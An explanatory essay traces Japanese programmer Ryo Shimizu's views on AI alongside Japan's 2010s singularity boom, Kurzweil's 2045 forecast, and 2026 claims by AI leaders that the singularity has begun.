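# Ryo Shimizu on the singularity, from the mid-2010s to the years after ChatGPT

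## Ryo Shimizu and Japan's singularity boom

Ryo Shimizu (清水亮), born in 1976, is a Japanese programmer who founded the software company UEI and the AI company Ghelia and has written several books on programming and AI for general readers. UEI began joint AI research with a Sony laboratory in 2014, around the time the technological singularity was becoming a popular subject in Japan. The singularity is a predicted point at which machines exceed human intelligence and then drive technical progress faster than people can foresee.

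Shimizu comes from Nagaoka, in Niigata Prefecture. According to the Nippon.com profile *Shimizu Ryō*, he helped develop the operating system for a Microsoft games console while he was a student at the University of Electro-Communications. He joined the internet company Dwango in 1998 and was vice president of its North American arm until he set up UEI in 2003. In an undated podcast note, the technology news site TechWave introduced him as one of the people a state agency for information technology had named "genius programmer/super creator".

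Shimizu told Washio, in *あらゆる産業がAI化する時代を、僕らが作る* ("We will build the age in which every industry runs on AI"), that he found he could not manage an organisation of more than 20 people, and UEI had grown to around 130. He decided to make something simply because he wanted to, and made the enchantMOON, a 2013 tablet for handwriting and handwritten programming. The tablet led Sony Computer Science Laboratories (Sony CSL) to approach him. In 2014, UEI and Sony CSL started a joint programme called the Delta Project, which produced AI tools for handwriting, image recognition and searching technical documents, according to Sony CSL's *Spin Out from Cybernetic Intelligence*.

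Ghelia came out of that work. UEI, Sony CSL and the American firm WiL set it up in June 2017, and late that year Sony CSL announced that Shimizu would step down as president of UEI to run it. Its first product, GHELIA Studio, was meant to let people with no programming skill train a deep learning system by uploading their own data. Deep learning, the method behind the AI boom of the 2010s, trains many-layered neural networks on data. Shimizu was still Ghelia's president and chief executive when he spoke to Washio, some time after October 2020, and was also a visiting researcher at the University of Tokyo. In 2026 DeveloperZine's interview *教養とは、トークンを減らす技術である* introduced him as Ghelia's founder.

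His books include a course in programming as part of a general education and *Yoku wakaru jinkōchinō* (Understanding AI). The second appears in the Nippon.com profile, which describes him as head of UEI, so he was explaining AI to the public by about 2017, when the boom was still new.

### How Kurzweil arrived at 2045

AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do most intellectual work a person can do, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in almost every intellectual field. Japanese writers of the 2010s often used a different threshold for superintelligence. The physicist Takuya Matsuda, who did more than anyone to popularise the idea of the singularity in Japan, called an AI superintelligent only if it exceeded the intellectual ability of all humanity combined, and defined the singularity as the moment when one did. He offered this definition to Japanese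 computer scientists in *来たるべきシンギュラリティと超知能の驚異と脅威* ("Wonder and horror of the coming singularity and superintelligence") (Matsuda, 2014). Tsukamoto (2015), in *編集にあたって* ("From the editor"), emphasised what happens next, when machines that outthink people take over the advance of science and progress accelerates sharply.

The term "AGI" was also ambiguous. In the conference paper *2045 年問題* ("The 2045 problem"), Matsuda (2014) treated general AI as another name for "strong" AI, by which he meant AI with consciousness. His test for it was the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell them apart. But a machine might do most of a person's intellectual work without being conscious. The forecasts of the period were based on the speed of computers, which has no obvious bearing on consciousness.

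The dates come from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil and his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He starts from Moore's law, named after Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel. According to Hiroguchi's *シンギュラリティとは* ("What is the singularity?"), Moore announced in 1965 that the complexity of integrated circuits was doubling every year. Later versions of the law describe slower doubling, and Matsuda's *技術的特異点* ("The technological singularity", 2012) gives the period as one to two years.

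If computing power doubles every 18 months, it grows by a factor of about one million in thirty years, since that is 20 doublings and 2^20 is 1,048,576. The result depends heavily on the doubling period. Over the same thirty years, doubling every year gives a factor of about a billion, and doubling every two years gives about 33,000.

In his second step, Kurzweil extends the rule from chips to technologies in general, which he says improve exponentially. He calls this the law of accelerating returns. As Tokuda (2015) explains in *シンギュラリティをめぐる論点* ("Points at issue around the singularity"), Kurzweil answers the objection that every technology eventually hits a ceiling by arguing that a new one has taken over each time the old one neared its limit. Calculating machines went from relays to vacuum tubes, transistors and then large integrated circuits, and the growth continued through every change.

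From there, Kurzweil predicts that machines will reach human level and pass the Turing test around 2029, and that progress will continue beyond that level, with the singularity arriving around 2045. He expects microscopic robots in the bloodstream to connect human brains to computers, so that human and machine intelligence merge.

Tsukamoto quotes the passage in which Kurzweil derives the second date. Kurzweil predicts that by the mid-2040s a thousand dollars will buy 10^26 calculations per second, and that the intelligence created in a single year, at a total cost of about a trillion dollars, will be about a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence today. At that price, a trillion dollars buys a billion thousand-dollar machines, which together perform 10^35 calculations per second. If that is a billion times the human total, all humans together perform 10^26 calculations per second,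 or roughly 10^16 each in a world of ten billion people.

Exponential growth makes this argument less sensitive to errors than it may seem. If Kurzweil's figure for the brain is too low by a factor of a thousand, about ten more doublings make up the difference. At 18 months each, they delay the singularity by 15 years, so he could still be right about the century.

Kurzweil's forecast would fail if his curve measured the wrong thing. Calculations per second measure how fast a machine runs a program, and a faster machine running a payroll program only finishes the payroll sooner. Intelligence also requires a program that produces it, or a method by which the machine can find one. In 2015 Yuji Ichisugi, who was trying to build human-like AI by copying the workings of the brain, listed two obstacles: working out the brain's algorithms and reducing the cost of computation. Moore's law helps with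 the second. The journalist Markoff (2016) emphasized the first, pointing out that scientists had no good model of human intelligence for a computer to simulate. He also recalled that in the early 1960s John McCarthy, the mathematician who named artificial intelligence, assured the Pentagon, which was funding his work, that a machine as intelligent as a person was only ten years away. Such failed forecasts are a reason to distrust confident dates, but they do not identify the flaw in Kurzweil's reasoning.

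Believers in the singularity answered by pointing to deep learning. A deep network learns the useful features in its data by itself, so nobody has to write down how to recognise a cat. Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo could cite recent results. In February 2015 Microsoft's image recognition system reached an error rate of 4.9%, against 5.1% for humans, and Google reached 4.8% a month later. Data and computing power had succeeded at a task for which programmers had failed for decades to write an algorithm. The real disagreement in 2015 was about how far this approach would work beyond image recognition, a question to which Kurzweil's curve was irrelevant.

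### The boom in Japan

Matsuda's popular book *2045年問題* (The 2045 Problem) gave the Japanese debate its slogan. He dates the book to 2013 in his own reference list, though other accounts give 2012. The name recalls the Year 2000 computer problem, and Hiroguchi made the comparison openly, writing that the year 2000 had passed with little trouble but that the impact of 2045 would be on an entirely different scale.

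In his 2014 conference paper, Matsuda called a sustainable society run on renewable energy a pipe dream. He thought that either industrial civilisation would exhaust its resources and fall back into a stone age by the end of the century, or humanity would become something more than human, with the singularity as the dividing line. He also worried about who would educate AI. He thought an AI educated by Westerners would take on Christian values and one educated by the Chinese would take on a China-centred view of the world, so Japan might need a strong AI of its own with a Japanese spirit. Very little of this appears in Kurzweil's writing.

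In January 2015 the Information Processing Society of Japan, the country's main body of computer scientists, published a special issue of its magazine on whether the singularity was 30 years away. In the introduction, Tsukamoto complained that the idea was still little known in Japan, received hardly any research money and had no place in the government's long-term science strategy. His complaint was soon out of date, and by June Hiroguchi (2015), in *シンギュラリティの最新動向* ("Latest trends in the singularity"), could list a series on the public broadcaster NHK, a study group at the communications ministry and a state robotics programme that was putting 80% of its effort into AI.

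Masayuki Hiroguchi, a consultant at the office equipment maker Ricoh, was among the most fervent contributors to the special issue. In *シンギュラリティのもたらすビジネスインパクト* ("The business impact of the singularity"), Hiroguchi (2015) argued that the singularity's arrival was beyond debate because the United States and Europe were racing towards it. He called it humanity's last revolution, said that a country that lost the race would get no second chance, and wanted Japan to put it ahead of everything else. The inference is weak, because the race is evidence that these countries believe in the singularity, and people have often believed in and paid for things that never came.

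The same issue included a sceptical essay by Pegio-Yukio Gunji of Waseda University. In *シンギュラリティ*, whose subtitle means roughly "not budging an inch", Gunji (2015) criticised the fear that computers will leave people with nothing to do, though he did not dispute the growth of computing power. He thought this fear made sense only if all mental activity sits on a single scale of value. Where such a scale exists, as in a game of shogi (Japanese chess), one player can beat another and take over the job. But when two people taste a grilled saury, their experiences differ without either being better, so Gunji would have no reason to stop eating the fish even if a computer could taste it. He likewise considered uploading minds into computers an illusion, because any program that modelled his judgement would be one model among many and could never replace the judgement itself.

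This has some force as an argument against replacing persons, but it does not refute most of the forecast. Gunji granted that machine intelligences would enter human society and interfere with it, but he thought that living things cope with outside intrusions all the time. A translator who expects to lose her work, or a general who expects to lose a war, can accept everything he wrote about the saury and still be just as worried.

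On September 29, 2015, the magazine WIRED Japan held its "Tokyo Singularity Summit" with support from the economy ministry. *The Grand Hypothesis of "Singularity"* (2015), a report in the advertising group Dentsu's magazine Dentsu-ho, said that more than 600 people attended, tickets sold out quickly, and an overflow room was hastily added. Matsuda repeated Kurzweil's dates and warned that America was spending a hundred times as much as Japan on research. Ben Goertzel, a leading AGI researcher, cited expert forecasts with a median of 2040 for AGI and 2060 for superintelligence, noticeably later than Kurzweil's, but said he expected a shorter gap between the two. Hiroshi Yamakawa spoke for the AI laboratory at Dwango, the company Shimizu had left twelve years before.

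The boldest speaker was Motoaki Saito, a former radiologist whose company, PEZY Computing, built supercomputers. His machines had recently taken the top three places in a world ranking for energy efficiency. He believed that with enough money he could build a computer 100 times as fast as Japan's K computer by 2020. He expected such machines to bring on a "pre-singularity" within ten years, long before 2045. He predicted that productivity would then grow without limit, medicine would advance rapidly, people would be free of the problems of making a living, and a nation's power would come to equal the capability of its supercomputers. He also planned to pack the equivalent of a human brain's neurons and synapses into 800 cubic centimetres. Matsuda saw him as Japan's chance to overtake its rivals. He told the young people in the hall that since Saito would build the hardware, he wanted them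 to create the software, the "master algorithms", which would mean overcoming the whole of Ichisugi's first obstacle.

Saito's timetable relied on his claim, reported by Dentsu-ho, that performance had risen a trillionfold between Intel's first microprocessor in 1971 and 2011, and at the same pace would be up 1,126 trillionfold by 2021. These figures are almost exactly 2 to the 40th power and 2 to the 50th, the result of doubling every year for 40 and 50 years, so they seem to have been calculated from an assumed yearly doubling rather than measured on any machine. With a doubling every 18 months, the figure for 2021 would be about 11 billion, a hundred thousand times smaller.

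## What Shimizu wrote about the singularity before ChatGPT

Shimizu published a popular book on deep learning in October 2016, a year after Motoaki Saito told the Tokyo summit to expect a pre-singularity within ten years. He does not mention the singularity, AGI or superintelligence in a 2017 article or in an interview from between late 2020 and ChatGPT's release in November 2022. He also gives no year in either text for when machines will match people. He published far more than these two texts, so they don't prove that he had no view on the subject, but he explains in them what he thought machines had recently learned to do, and why.

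The book, *よくわかる人工知能* (Understanding AI), came out seven months after AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol. Its subtitle offers the secrets of deep learning that only people at the cutting edge know. According to the publisher's summary in the National Diet Library catalogue, leading researchers from Toyota, the University of Tokyo and supercomputer development talk about the real state of the AI business, and readers will get an early look at "the future of 2025". The publisher wrote that line and attached no event to the year, so it is not a forecast by Shimizu or a date for the singularity. Any prediction in such a book might also come from one of the researchers rather than from him.

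According to the same entry, Shimizu was by then back at Dwango part-time, heading a section in the chairman's office while running UEI.

### Machines that learn without being told how

Shimizu very probably wrote *Deep Learning’s Rise Leaves Japan Playing AI Catchup*, which Nippon.com published in Japanese on March 30, 2017. The site's profile *Shimizu Ryō* lists one article by him, and its date, two weeks later, would fit the English translation.

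He opens with AlphaGo's 4–1 victory, which he says effectively meant that AI had overtaken humans in one of the few areas where they were still better. This is the closest he comes in the article to comparing machines with people in general. He may have been thinking only of board games. Taken literally, the claim would mean that machines had already overtaken people at nearly everything, which was false in 2017, when no program could write a decent essay or tidy a kitchen.

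The article divides AI into three generations. The first covers the ideas of the mathematician Alan Turing, including neural networks. The second is signal and information processing, which Shimizu thought still occupied more than 90% of AI researchers, and the third is deep learning. He credits the second generation with the World Wide Web and Google's search engine. Few people would call the web AI, and under a definition that broad, AI can progress without getting closer to a machine that thinks like a person.

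In Shimizu's account, faster hardware made deep learning possible. The idea of a program that learns from data was old, but it was neglected until computers became powerful enough, from the early 2000s, to run large networks on vast amounts of data. Kurzweil's supporters could have used this as an example of more computing power making a neglected idea work. But Shimizu was explaining something that had already happened, and he did not project the growth in computing power into the future.

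Shimizu also did not think computing power was enough. Japan had plenty of it, and Saito's machines had led the world in energy efficiency, yet he thought the country was far behind because it had too few experts. Little happened in machine learning in the 1990s, so few experts came out of that decade, and he wrote that hardly any Japanese university had a dedicated deep learning researcher. He said many of the professors then setting up programmes were "little better than novices in the field". When the economy ministry asked him to help plan two sessions on deep learning for the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's June 2016 meeting, one academic joked that nobody would come to a session with "deep learning" in its title.

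His best argument in the article is about translation. Japanese researchers had put most of their resources into analysing the structure of language because they believed intelligence could be logically understood and then rebuilt. In November 2016, Google released a translation system that skipped this analysis. A single neural network learned from countless examples how to translate sentences, and the translations improved sharply. Shimizu concluded that Japanese researchers had to accept that this might be the way forward or risk continuing down a dead end.

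The first half of this argument works, since one good translation system built without that knowledge refutes the claim that people must work out how language works before a machine can translate well. Shimizu's warning about a dead end needs more support. Linguistic analysis might still improve a learned system, and some researchers study language to understand people, so a better translation machine wouldn't answer their questions.

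If a network can find its own method in the data, Ichisugi's first obstacle, working out the brain's algorithms, may be smaller than he supposed. Shimizu did not draw this conclusion, and translation alone would not justify it. Centuries of translation have left an enormous supply of sentences paired with their translations, but nobody has a comparable supply of scientific problems paired with the thoughts that solved them.

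His other example was AlphaGo, but his account of it is partly wrong. He describes two neural networks, a "value network" for judging positions and a "policy network" for choosing moves, and says DeepMind trained the program on records of past matches and then set the two networks against each other. In fact, the policy network played earlier versions of itself, and the value network learned from games like these to predict the winner. During a match, AlphaGo also tried out possible continuations with a search procedure written by people, the same kind that earlier Go programs had used. So AlphaGo is weaker evidence than Google's translator for the view that learning can replace human design, although learning clearly raised Go programs from good amateur to champion level.

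The University of Electro-Communications, where Shimizu had studied, closed its ten-year-old computer Go tournament in March 2017 after AlphaGo's victory. Shimizu ended the article by welcoming the money that Toyota, the robot maker FANUC and others were putting into AI, and hoping it would pay off soon.

### From the Go board to the balance sheet

In the interview with Washio, Shimizu used Go to make a larger claim. He had attended AI conferences around the world, he said, and what most amazed the people there was that a machine could win at Go, far more than that it could tell a dog from a cat. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

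1. To win at Go, a player has to analyse the position, judge it and form a strategy.
2. AI can win at Go.
3. So AI can analyse, judge and form strategies.
4. Management decisions also depend on analysing information, such as a company's profit and loss account and balance sheet, and judging what to do.
5. So an AI that has learned from a large amount of data can make such decisions, and more accurately than people.

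The third step is reasonable if "judge" just means choosing well, whether or not the machine has anything like a Go player's feeling for the board.

The fifth is the problem. In Go, the rules never change, both players can see everything, each game ends with a clear result, and a program can play millions of games against itself. A chief executive deciding whether to buy a rival has none of these advantages. The accounts don't show what competitors are planning, the result may take years to appear, and nobody can rerun those years without the purchase. Shimizu's condition, a large amount of data, is therefore the hard part, and victory at Go gives little reason to think that companies can meet it.

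Ghelia's own work shows what was possible and how much data it took. With the tutoring company Trygroup, it built a system that identifies a pupil's strengths and weaknesses from a test of about ten minutes. Education companies had typically used tests lasting several hours and left teachers to interpret the results. Another system chose the questions a pupil should practise to get into a particular university. Makoto Saito, Ghelia's vice president (a different man from the supercomputer builder), told Washio that suitable algorithms were already public and that the quality of the data decided who won. Trygroup's existing data was not good enough, so tens of thousands of pupils sat specially written tests. A company can't collect data on acquisitions this way, because it can't make tens of thousands of them to learn which kinds succeed.

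Shimizu's conclusion about management could come true through many separate systems, one trained on accounts, another on school tests and another on Go, none of which could do the others' work. So even if he was right, he had not described AGI. To reach the singularity, machines would also have to take over research and speed it up, which he did not discuss.

He did say that people, as the only intelligent beings, had until then made the final decisions in business and elsewhere, and that AI was greatly changing this. But being right more often does not give someone the authority to decide, as his own position at Ghelia showed. Shimizu had made all the final decisions at UEI, but he delegated authority at Ghelia and said he then had about 90% less to do. Saito recalled that Shimizu took some time to accept that even he could not give orders outside his own area. An AI that read the accounts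 better than the chief executive would still need someone to give it the authority to decide, and someone to answer for its mistakes.

Shimizu was less specific about employment. He thought AI would change the world because it could take over analysis and judgement that only people had been able to do, but he did not say what would happen to the people who had been doing that work. Saito said that the role of Trygroup's teachers would change considerably, while Shimizu spoke about the client's income, saying that better marks could bring in new pupils and perhaps allow higher fees. Neither man raised the danger of people losing control of AI. Washio's biographical note describes Shimizu as devoted to building an "environment where people and AI live together", but the phrase is too vague to show whether he expected anything like Kurzweil's merger of the two.

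AI seemed to Shimizu to be at a similar stage to the internet in 1994, when he entered university. Companies promising to do business on the internet were appearing one after another then, while many people doubted that society would change quickly. The comparison is a reasonable answer to someone who dismisses AI because its early products are disappointing, though many technologies that attracted both eager start-ups and doubters came to nothing. It also gives no support to the idea of a singularity, because the internet did not design its own successor.

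Shimizu also told Washio that Ghelia's specialist tools were still not easy enough for users who knew nothing about AI. The only date he gave for anything in AI was for a consumer product, which he had planned to launch early the following year, but the pandemic had already forced him to change that plan.

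## What Shimizu has said about AGI since ChatGPT and GPT-4

Searches found no statement by Shimizu on AGI, superintelligence or the singularity, including any prediction of when they will arrive, from after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. He writes a great deal online and may well have discussed them there. He did talk about AI's effect on programming in an interview with AIdiver, a Japanese AI outlet. In October 2026, DeveloperZine, a magazine for software developers, published two articles drawn from that interview.

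### A spreadsheet in half an hour

The first article begins with vibe coding, which means describing the software you want to an AI in ordinary language and letting it write the code. The term dates from February 2025. According to DeveloperZine's introduction, a little more than a year and a half later AI had gone well beyond prototypes and could write a clone of a spreadsheet program in 30 minutes.

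How impressive this is depends on how much of the original the clone reproduces. A student could write a grid that adds up columns, but Microsoft Excel has hundreds of functions and has to open files made decades ago. A spreadsheet is also an easier request than a new kind of program. Programmers have been copying spreadsheets since the early 1980s, so the design already exists, and an AI may have learned from plenty of published code. Anyone can start checking the result by typing in some numbers.

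The article's title is Shimizu's remark that general education is a technique for reducing tokens. Tokens are the small chunks of text that a large language model reads and writes, and developers usually pay for a model by the token. He presumably means that educated people can ask for things briefly. Someone who doesn't know the term "pivot table" may need a paragraph instead of two words to request one, and may still get the wrong thing. Educated people's advantage will shrink if models get better at interpreting clumsy requests.

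The second article, *AI時代に求められるエンジニアは「誰かのために何かを思いつける人」* (2026) ("The engineer the AI age needs is someone who can think of something for somebody"), is about what is left for engineers. Writing programs used to be most of an engineer's job, but engineers now spend more of their time waiting for AI to finish the code. Shimizu thinks what remains for them is "being human", and that skill at writing code matters less. He thinks value is moving to psychology, general education and ordinary kindness, such as picking up an empty can when nobody is looking.

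Shimizu had not told Washio what would happen to people whose work AI took over. Here he gives an answer for engineers, and part of it is convincing. If code takes almost no effort to write, knowing which program would help whom becomes the scarce skill. An engineer who notices that her aunt can't read the pharmacy's app has found something worth building. But there may not be enough of this work for every engineer. If one considerate engineer with an AI can do the work of ten, the other nine may lose their jobs even if they are just as considerate.

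"Being human" could also mean two things here. Shimizu might think that AI can't work out what other people need. That would count against AGI having arrived, since working out what people need is intellectual work, but it is doubtful. A chatbot can already give a sensible list of what an elderly woman with poor eyesight might want from a pharmacy app. Or he might think that people will still want another person to do this for them, even if a machine could do it as well. That could be true however capable AI became, because no machine can become human. So his remark is compatible with AGI being decades away and with it being here already.

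### From programming to AGI

The spreadsheet clone is evidence about programming, and how much it adds to a case for AGI depends on the definition.

One definition of AGI requires breadth, meaning that the AI can do most of a person's intellectual work. Programming is one kind of intellectual work, but it draws on many others. A programmer has to understand some accounting to write accounting software, and some physics to write a flight simulator. An AI that could write any program a person can write would therefore already have much of the required breadth. A clone of existing accounting software shows much less, because the people who designed the original had already worked out what accountants need.

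OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Shimizu says AI has taken over much of what engineers used to do, which may amount to most of one well-paid occupation. But programmers are only a small share of the workforce, and much other paid work, such as nursing, cooking and building, is physical. AI could take over all programming and still fall far short of OpenAI's definition. It could even do all office work, which would probably satisfy the first definition, without meeting OpenAI's if physical jobs make up enough of the economy.

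### Has the singularity begun?

Programming has a more direct connection with the singularity because AI is itself software, so an AI that writes better AI could speed up its own progress. In August, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that leading AI developers believed their technology had reached the singularity, which the article described as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, had said that we were "standing in the foothills of the singularity".

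In a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on October 17, 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told economists, bankers and policymakers to expect significant and rapid change. Introducing the text of the speech in *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) wrote that it was evident "we're in the early stages of the singularity", though people might quibble over the details. His main reason was that AI was beginning to work at the frontier of human science, sometimes autonomously. He also acknowledged that he was both describing what was happening in AI and helping to make it happen, which gives him a close view of the evidence and an interest in how others see it.

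Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, thinks the singularity is very close but still to come. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, reports that he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" on a podcast released on December 6. He expected AI to make discoveries that people had thought impossible, such as nanobots, a space elevator and a cure for the common cold. But he described full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own intelligence without human input, as a button that people had yet to push, and he was not very confident that pushing it would go well for them. Although he called himself a natural "tech accelerationist", he thought the process would need limits on how fast and how far it could go, and that governments would need to limit how intelligent models could become relative to people.

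Clark and Altman may disagree more about the meaning of "singularity" than about AI. Sanders notes that the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold. It has probably begun under the definition in Axios, but that definition is so loose that one could date the beginning to the last century, when engineers were already using computers to design faster chips. Clark's evidence is not enough under the usual, stricter definition. An AI that does original science has met or passed human ability in some fields, but a list of discoveries can't show whether science as a whole is now moving too fast for people to foresee.

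A sceptic can accept that AI writes software very quickly and still doubt that the singularity has begun, because writing code is only part of AI research. If coding takes up half of a project's time, an AI that wrote all the code instantly would only double the project's speed. If coding takes up 90% of the time, the project would go ten times as fast. The rest of the time is spent choosing experiments, waiting for computers to train new models, and working out what the results mean.

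The best reply to the sceptic is that AI could choose the experiments and interpret the results as well as write the code. Only the computing time would then remain, and better algorithms could reduce that too. Clark's observation that AI sometimes does science autonomously matters more here than any speed record in programming. The engineer Shimizu described in October still decides what to make and for whom, whereas in a full singularity machines would make most such decisions about research.
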